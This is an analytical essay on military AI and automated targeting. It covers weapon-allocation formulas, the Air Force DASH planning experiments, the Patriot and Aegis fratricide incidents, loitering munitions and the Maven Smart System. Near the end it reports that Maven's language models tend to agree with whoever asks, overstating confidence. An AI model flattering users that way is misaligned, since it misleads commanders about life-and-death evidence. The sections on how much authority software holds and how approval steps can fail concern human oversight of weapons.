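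### Choices inside the calculation

A commander can set a minimum level of protection for the depot that doesn't depend on the depot's assigned value. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds such limits to the formula by capping the chance that a particular threat gets through. A cap of 30 per cent on the depot's missile guarantees the depot one interceptor. But the caps can require more interceptors than the defender has. Holding both missiles to 10 per cent would take four, and the defender has three, so no plan meets both caps and somebody has to decide which one to relax.

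Norkin also includes the cost of the weapons. If an interceptor costs 2.5 in the units used for the port and depot, the program fires one at each missile and keeps the third, because the third would save only 2.1. That may be sensible if another attack is likely. But whoever entered the cost has also decided how much danger to the port is acceptable to preserve the stockpile.

The best allocation also depends on which objective the commander picks. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three objectives for a defender who fires in rounds and sees after each round which threats remain: clearing all the threats as soon as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible. In the port example, a program that maximised the chance of stopping both missiles would rate sending two interceptors to the port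 and sending two to the depot equally, since either plan succeeds about 64 per cent of the time. But sending two to the depot leaves the port more than three times as likely to be hit.

Chen and colleagues also find that it often works well simply to spread shots evenly over the remaining threats, ignoring how hard each one is to stop. This rule is optimal if all the threats are equally hard to stop, or if the defender has only two shots per round. If the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds on average to clear them. Chen and colleagues particularly recommend it when nobody knows how hard the threats are to stop. But their model treats every threat as equally important, so it wouldn't suit a defender who cares much more about the port.

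A defender can also do better by seeing the results of the first shots before firing the rest. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and saves the third for whichever survives, choosing the one aimed at the port if both survive. The expected loss falls from 2.10 to 1.51 with the same three interceptors. This works only if there is time for a second shot, and the standard formula can't represent it because the formula assumes that all the weapons fire at once.

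The probabilities are uncertain too. If the missile heading for the port is a new model that interceptors stop only 40 per cent of the time, sending two interceptors to the port and one to the depot is still the best plan, but the true expected loss is 4.80, while the screen shows 2.10. The formula also assumes that weapons fail independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor always fools the next, a second interceptor adds nothing, and the expected loss at the port is 3.00 instead of 0.90.

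The standard formula, when used to plan an attack, has no term for civilians. Programmers could add a penalty for expected civilian deaths, but they would have to state how many deaths equal one destroyed launcher, and the program would apply that ratio to every strike. They could instead set a limit on expected deaths, but a limit of nine would treat one death and nine as equally acceptable. Neither method can replace the commander's judgement of a particular strike.

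### The 2025 DASH experiments

The port example uses only numbers, but a headquarters receives many facts as messages and spreadsheets, and a strike may also need a tanker, a jammer and a data link. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, also pairs targets with weapons, but the US Air Force has published direct comparisons of people and software from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Over about two weeks in Las Vegas, software teams write tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The managers then try the tools in simulated combat.

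Each sprint covers a small part of a larger scheme. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each decision feeds the next. One is whether an object should become a target, another is which weapon is best for it, and another is how to build the plan around that weapon.

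DASH 1, an April 2025 experiment, tested how staff decide what to do with an object. US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, they decided seven times as fast with the tools, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said the software's errors were "on par with human error". Because the AI run came second, some of the gain could come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make a trained crew seven times as fast. A better design would have given half the staff the tools in the first run.

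DASH 2, in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools that read a tasking order and returned a ranked list of weapons and other capabilities, often with reasons. The options included aircraft, Navy destroyers, Army missile defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how the teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations while battle managers beside them pointed out mistakes.

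*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) gives the most quoted result. People took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what, when and to which target. Software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times as fast per plan. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the speed-up was sixteen-fold. The two figures can't measure the same thing, since even the total times differ by a factor of 120. Neither figure shows how long a person needs to read the plans and choose one.

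Checking the software's options could take considerable time. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article, that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, and anyone checking them all as they appeared would have about 0.6 seconds for each. A battle manager would look at only the top few, so the ranking determines which options get human attention. Ohlund said that the software ranked its options by the commander's intent, but the order depends on how the software interprets that intent.

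Some of the options were unworkable. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. In the formula, that means using the probability of success for a clear sky. He told Breaking Defense that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks, and that a human would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future.

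More encouragingly, Henley reports in the official article that a single change to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. The higher figure is an estimate. If it is right, many of the errors had one cause, and programmers can fix such errors quickly once they find the cause. But even at 90 per cent, a list of 300 options would contain 30 bad ones. These would do much more harm at the top of the list than at the bottom, and the published percentages don't show where they ranked.

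The software also suggested options that people would have missed. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft for a closer look at something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. That lack of training makes the software more useful to him, but it also makes him less able to spot its wrong suggestions.

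In DASH 3, held in September, American, Canadian and British staff had to produce complete plans for problems ranging from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which are outputs that a language model makes up.

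### How much the 97 per cent supports

This comparison sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against typical human performance, at 48 per cent. When an experimenter tests several tools and reports the highest score, part of that score may be luck. The 49-point gap is probably too large to be all luck, but without the other tools' scores, nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether the typical tool beat the people.

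The winning team also did a lot of work beforehand, which the reported time of under a minute does not include. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of how well each missile and jammer performs. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 commentary, warns that with the incomplete intelligence of a real war, the same software could produce "elegant but flawed outputs" that only an experienced planner would catch.

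The people worked under unfavourable conditions. The organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but not the other kinds, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they knew. Ohlund said that people, unlike the computer, forgot or misremembered details from the briefing.

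The comparison still has some value under these conditions, because the data was new to the software as well and a real war would present staff with unfamiliar problems at bad moments. DASH 3 is fairly good evidence about a mixed crew facing a surprise, but much weaker evidence about an experienced crew planning the kind of strike it has practised for years.

The Air Force ran the experiment, scored the plans itself and hopes to buy tools of this kind. It may have scored them fairly, but "viable" leaves room for judgement, and scorers who know which plans came from a machine can favour one side without meaning to. Scores from an outside panel that didn't know where the plans came from would be more convincing.

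Weather caused the bad match that Claude gave as an example from DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather. Staff instead announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that software had learned to avoid choosing infrared weapons under cloud.

A plan can be viable without being lawful or wise. War on the Rocks describes viability as roughly whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. By that standard, a plan to bomb the missile truck while it is parked beside the farmhouse could get a perfect score, and so could a plan to destroy something harmless, such as a drainpipe. DefenseScoop notes that battle managers consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, but the published DASH 3 scores don't report that risk separately.

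One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps. The result does support the narrower claim that, once people have prepared the data, software can produce feasible plans much faster than a staff can, and the best software makes fewer basic mistakes than people working on an unfamiliar problem. The DASH 3 tools also came out of a two-week sprint, so longer development would probably raise the scores.

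### What the 2026 experiments add

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in an experiment called MASH, which Henley describes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the capabilities that could produce each effect, and a third added whatever else the best matches needed. In each simulation the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

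One captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single one had taken a week earlier. Practice may again explain some of the improvement, and it is unclear from his account how many of the extra taskings were sound. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

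Accuracy matters more when each tool's output feeds the next. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. A later tool might correct an earlier one's mistake, or it might produce a convincing plan based on that mistake. Testing the tools separately wouldn't show which happens more often, so the figure to look for in the Air Force's analysis, when it is published, is the share of final plans that are valid.

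According to Ohlund, an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but can prepare the options for a general who does. He wants computers to prepare these options so that the staff can present the "highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". As with the single nomination, the software would influence the decision without having formal authority to make it.

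*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force) describes the latest DASH, held in July 2026, in which teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Changing the rules was a useful addition, because a plan that is permissible when the software starts work may not be when it finishes. Software from the research laboratory measured the crew's performance with and without the tools during the runs, so the comparison at least used the same measure for both, though the host unit still wrote the scenarios.

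The official account gives no speed or validity figures for the July experiment. Ohlund said the series is moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Scorers will find these harder to mark than the earlier problems, because they can't check a commander's choice between defending the port and the depot in the same way as they check whether an aircraft has enough fuel.

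## Where have machines already been given authority to fire?

Some air and missile defence systems have had formal authority to fire for decades, longer than any other weapons. *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defences that can engage targets by themselves under human supervision, for use when an attack leaves a person too little time to respond. The tools in the DASH experiments, by contrast, only recommended plans.

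### Setting the conditions in advance

The simplest case is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship at close range. The crew's main decision is when to switch it on. Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament that once the crew puts Phalanx in automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate supervision.

Aegis, the system that runs the radar and missiles on many US warships, allows much finer instructions. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a complete weapon system "from detection to kill". According to Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, crews program it with "doctrine statements", which are if–then rules about an object's position, height, course, speed and reply to the electronic friend-or-foe challenge.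 A rule might, roughly, tell Aegis to classify an object as a hostile missile if it is fast, low and closing on the ship and gives no friendly reply.

Crews write the statements before a deployment, based on known threats in the region, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. If an object then meets the conditions, Aegis can calculate an interception, choose a weapon and launch it. The software therefore determines whether a particular object is of the kind the crew decided in advance to shoot at.

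In practice the Navy rarely lets Aegis fire on its own. According to Montgomery, it deliberately requires human action before firing, through both the doctrine statements and a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. She found two reasons in interviews with operators, who regard the decision to kill as the captain's and don't fully trust the system. They find it hard to predict how the doctrine statements will interact, and near a coast any radar can show false objects or miss real ones.

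Montgomery thinks this caution could sink a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose crew has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission. The interceptors launch too late, and supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. Real crews would also have little time. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a crew that first detects it 25 kilometres away has about 25 seconds to identify it, decide and fire.

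### What the operator can still do

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, dates from the same period as Aegis and works similarly, but the Army trained its crews very differently. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes.

| Arrangement | What the software does | If nobody acts | What the operator can do |
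|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Displays objects and helps with calculations | No shot | Identify the object, choose the weapon and fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Also classifies objects and prepares the engagement | No shot | Authorise or refuse the shot, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Also starts the engagement | Patriot fires | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
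| Aegis, as the Navy normally uses it | Classifies objects and selects a weapon | No shot | Authorise or refuse the shot, or lock the launchers |

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that once it is on, operators have few chances to influence how the software conducts an engagement. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and other clutter, where misidentification is much more likely.

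When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. Crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war. Hawley warned in an unpublished paper the following year that the Army would run into trouble.

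### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery's crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them.

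A reply identifying the Tornado as friendly would have prevented the mistake, but the aircraft's encrypted friend-or-foe system had a fault, probably a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

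The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and that the rules had contributed to the accident. Training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system had also contributed. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Whether the crew could realistically have waited depends on how long they had to decide, which is disputed. The British inquiry says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, says less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. A minute might have been enough to question the classification, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

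According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the US research centre CNAS, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator made the final decision to fire. The human therefore decided by the default test, but by the influence test the software largely determined the decision, because the crew had almost nothing else to go on.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. As Hawley describes it, they left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

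On 2 April, Patriot falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire. Either he didn't know which mode the software was in or he forgot. A launcher fired at the false target, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

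Hawley believes the missile switched on its own seeker, looked for the ballistic missile and found the aircraft instead. CNAS treats this as possible but says investigators never established the reason. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

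The officer made a decision without realising it, even though the standby arrangement appeared to keep a human in the loop by requiring a person's order to the launchers. An approval step works as a control only if the person knows what their approval will set off.

### How rare errors became likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) were mistakes.

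The board blamed weak links between air defence systems and the poor performance of the friend-or-foe equipment, which had already shown up in exercises. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not the war that took place. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

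Suppose there were two million such occasions, and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million. The expected number of mistakes is

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2$$

If the software also detected all nine real missiles, two of its 11 alarms would be false. The figure of two million and the error rate are made up, but they show how software that is almost always right about aircraft can still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases where it would fire. Testing it mainly against missiles would not reveal the problem.

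### What the Army changed

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003) reported on an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually instead of automatically. The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", apparently meaning batteries cut off from their headquarters. The Defense Science Board wanted software, displays and training that would give operators more control. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command reviewed the inquiry and recommended a friend-or-foe check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

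The quickest change came after the second loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that would have tested the rule. In 2017 the Air Force still controlled the authority to fire.

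CNAS says the Army has since corrected the problems behind the two losses, but Hawley disagrees. His evidence is more direct because his team observed the tests. The Army did begin teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that they still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

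### When people misread good data

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the captain ordered the missile launch after crew members told him that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code.

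The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew made a mistake despite having largely correct data. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both errors partly to software design decisions made years earlier, when the military left much of the development to contractors and gave the eventual users little say. This explanation still allows for human error on the Vincennes, since a system can record the right altitude without making it easy for a frightened crew to notice.

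Letting Aegis make the decision on the Vincennes would have saved the airliner only if the system's doctrine statements had excluded the plane. A broad rule about aircraft approaching the ship could have matched the airliner, just as a broad description of a missile matched the Tornado.

A more recent Aegis case involved both kinds of failure. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another F/A-18.

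The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts the Navy's investigation. The ship's friend-or-foe system and data link had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch didn't know the friend-or-foe system was down. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The investigators still judged the captain's decision to shoot wrong on the information available to him. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group, which left little time to train together. The Navy also found the friend-or-foe software problem on other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

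People make similar mistakes without an automated defence system. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, though early suspicion fell on a Patriot battery.

CNAS argues that human involvement still limited the damage in 2003, because crews could stop after a mistake. Different people also tend to make different mistakes, whereas the same software can repeat one error in every battery. This is a good reason to keep a person who can halt the system, even if that person is unlikely to catch the first error.

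### Attack weapons that choose after launch

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. Users of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy choose the search area and the type of signal to search for, but they do not need to know which radar it will hit or whether the area contains one.

A radar signal is a fairly distinctive sign of a military target. But it doesn't show who is beside the radar, so people have to estimate the civilian harm for the whole search area before they launch a loitering munition. The munition may be far from its users, and civilians may move into the area after launch. A Phalanx crew, by contrast, is on board the ship and can see much of what is happening around it.

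It is hard to judge from public descriptions how much loitering munitions select targets without an operator. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 models, using sources that include manufacturers' brochures and other marketing material. A brochure is reasonable evidence that a company offers a function, but not that the function works under jamming or that soldiers switch it on. Sales don't show that soldiers use it either, because many loitering munitions can wait for an operator to select the target.

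Automated final guidance, which both sides have used on some attack drones in Ukraine, usually gives the machine less authority. The operator finds a vehicle on the drone's video and marks it. Software then follows the vehicle in the image and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the US definitions, this resembles the "fire and forget" missiles that the Congressional Research Service lists as semi-autonomous, because the operator selects the target.

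Even so, if the link fails and a child runs into the road, nobody can call off the attack. Tracking a target can also involve choosing one. If the marked truck passes under trees and a similar truck comes out, the software has to determine whether it is the one the operator marked. A drone that loses its target and searches for another makes even more of the decision, because no person selected the second vehicle.

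A manufacturer could describe all these drones as "AI-guided", so the number an army has bought is weak evidence of how often machines choose targets in Ukraine. To find out, researchers would need records of individual strikes showing whether an operator marked the target, when the link failed, and whether the software could switch to another target.

### Why defence was the easier case

Even PAX, a Dutch group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, says in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that early defensive systems aimed at incoming projectiles raise far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that, landmines aside, autonomous targeting mostly began at sea and in the air, where there is generally less to confuse a sensor. On the other side of the debate, *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous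 Weapons* cites Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as proof that autonomous weapons can be effective and accurate. Both systems defend against incoming projectiles, so they are good evidence for weapons that do that job.

The job suited automation because the target was distinctive, there was very little time, the area was bounded and the purpose was defensive. The Patriot losses show that how distinctive a target is depends partly on its surroundings. A ballistic missile is distinctive, but a rule for recognising missiles also has to exclude thousands of friendly flights.

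The defensive purpose matters because it changes the cost of holding fire. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is hostile, $L$ the loss if a hostile object gets through, and $C$ the harm from shooting at a harmless one. If a shot would certainly work, firing has the lower expected cost when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If losing a ship would be 100 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold for firing is only about 1 per cent. If a force is hunting a truck, and letting it escape would be a tenth as bad as killing a family in the wrong truck, the threshold is about 91 per cent. The law requires more than meeting this threshold, since an attacker must also do what is feasible to verify a target. But the formula shows why firing on weak evidence might be defensible for a ship under attack and reckless in a search for trucks.

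| | Missile approaching a ship | Transmitting radar | Person, vehicle or building |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies it | Speed, height and course | Its signal | Often its use, behaviour or allegiance |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Often minutes or longer | Seconds to months |
| Area | Around the ship | The search area | Wherever the force allows a search |
| Cost of holding fire | Perhaps the ship | The radar keeps working | Often a missed opportunity |

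A person may be a soldier, a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender, and a gesture may be what distinguishes them. A truck can carry ammunition one day and vegetables the next. A building may shelter families a week after a headquarters has moved out. Because buildings don't move, staff usually have time to check them, and speed is usually not a reason to let a machine decide.

Tanks come closest to meeting the conditions, because they are easy to recognise and civilians don't drive them. Letting a machine decide to fire would be easier to justify on an open battlefield, with a small search area and a short time limit, than in a town. But Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so software that recognises the model perfectly may still be unable to tell which side a tank belongs to.

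## How much does the Maven Smart System decide?

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, has no weapons of its own, but it plays a part in almost every step of the kill chain. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January. Officials have published demonstrations of the software and large totals of targets struck, but very little about how often it is wrong or how often people overrule it.

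### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The first algorithms, which labelled objects on the screen, went to special operations troops in Somalia. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that these algorithms worked badly. The software assessed each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team also had to choose between marking an object with a box and covering it with a blob, which could hide whatever a person was carrying.

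*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts an early success in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes during a live raid whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of the algorithm's detections were still wrong at that stage.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir then built most of what became the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines the detections with other intelligence. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. Two years later the corps was using it to send Ukraine "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The corps sent 70 of them on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

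The name "Maven" can be confusing because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, runs a related program called NGA Maven. That program's computer-vision models are one of many inputs to the Smart System. In May 2025 the agency's director said NGA Maven had 20,000 users. Other accounts give the same figure for the Smart System, so it is unclear whether the two counts cover the same people.

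### One target from start to finish

Suppose Maven's users are looking for the missile truck from the earlier example. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of what would happen. It draws on official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds observations from an exercise and interviews with soldiers and developers, but withholds some details because the system is in use.

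The Maven Smart System puts drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has since grown. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. People still choose which feeds to admit and where to point the sensors. The Pentagon has not published a list of the feeds or explained how the screen warns users that a feed is out of date.

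**Detection.** Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target. According to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an undated newsletter item, the map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. These outlines depend on accurate records, so if the records still list a school as a barracks, the map may not mark it as a no-strike site.

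An analyst can look at the parts of an image that the software hasn't boxed, but the software exists largely to make that unnecessary, and nobody will ever check most of them. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

The models' current error rates are not public. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and had asked the developers to improve them. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. This is encouraging because it means some users were checking the output and felt free to reject it.

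During validation, an analyst reviews the software's label and confirms or corrects it. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The software may have been right every time, or the officer may have stopped checking carefully. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long analysts spend on each label and how many wrong labels they catch, and the Pentagon has released neither figure.

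**Target workflow.** Maven then passes the proposed target from the analysts to the people who choose targets, and on to the unit that will fire. The chain of command has to approve the request. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Automating those transfers leaves fewer chances to copy a coordinate wrongly, but each handover also gave someone a chance to question the target. It is not public how many independent sources a target now needs, or whether the software blocks a request that lacks a legal review.

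An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a strike. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance, fuel and similar limits, then selects one. How the algorithm weights these factors is not public. If time counts heavily, the top option for the missile truck may be the one that hits it while it is still parked beside the farmhouse. CSIS says the platform also brings in information about civilian populations, but does not say whether expected harm to them lowers an option's rank.

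The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors. Analysts then assess the damage and store their reports in the system. The public demonstrations do not show what the firing unit must check for itself before it shoots. The Pentagon has not published the stored reports, which could show how often Maven misidentified a target.

### What language models add

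In Maven, computer vision finds objects such as trucks in images, and language models help people use what the cameras and other sensors have found. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models speed up the work around a decision but do not pick out the targets in the video. Anthropic's Claude filled this role in Maven during the Iran war, although the Pentagon had by then moved to replace it after a dispute over terms of use.

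With a language model, an analyst can question the system in ordinary English or have it analyze uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An analyst hunting the launcher might ask which large trucks had visited a fuel depot at night during the past month. The answer could save days of searching, but it could also depend on dozens of detections that no person had checked individually.

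Palantir's tools let users build assistants for particular tasks. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked for courses of action and carried parts of a plan forward in the same window, but Palantir was still planning the features it illustrated. Neither example shows how US commanders use the tools in war.

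Some of these assistants have features that worry Davidovic. An assistant that explains an enemy's intentions is interpreting evidence, and one that recommends the next step is showing a little initiative. No public information shows whether any of them rewrites its own goals or retains information from past cases, so it would be premature to apply her whole argument to Maven.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Outsiders can't check either number because there is no published starting point or definition of "targeting". Manson notes that the models tend to agree with the person asking. A commander who asks whether a convoy is preparing to attack might therefore get a more confident "yes" than the evidence supports. Designers can make the model check its answer before displaying it, but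 if it misread the evidence the first time, it may do so again.

### What the target counts measure

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practises the process from finding targets to firing at them. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

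Officials and researchers have repeated the comparison many times. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, goes slightly further and says that the 20 people matched or even exceeded the earlier cell's performance. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, used the comparison again in 2026. These sources all repeat one finding and don't confirm it independently. The finding also compares an exercise with a war, and satellites, networks and computers improved during the two decades between the two cells. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but the ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't isolate its contribution.

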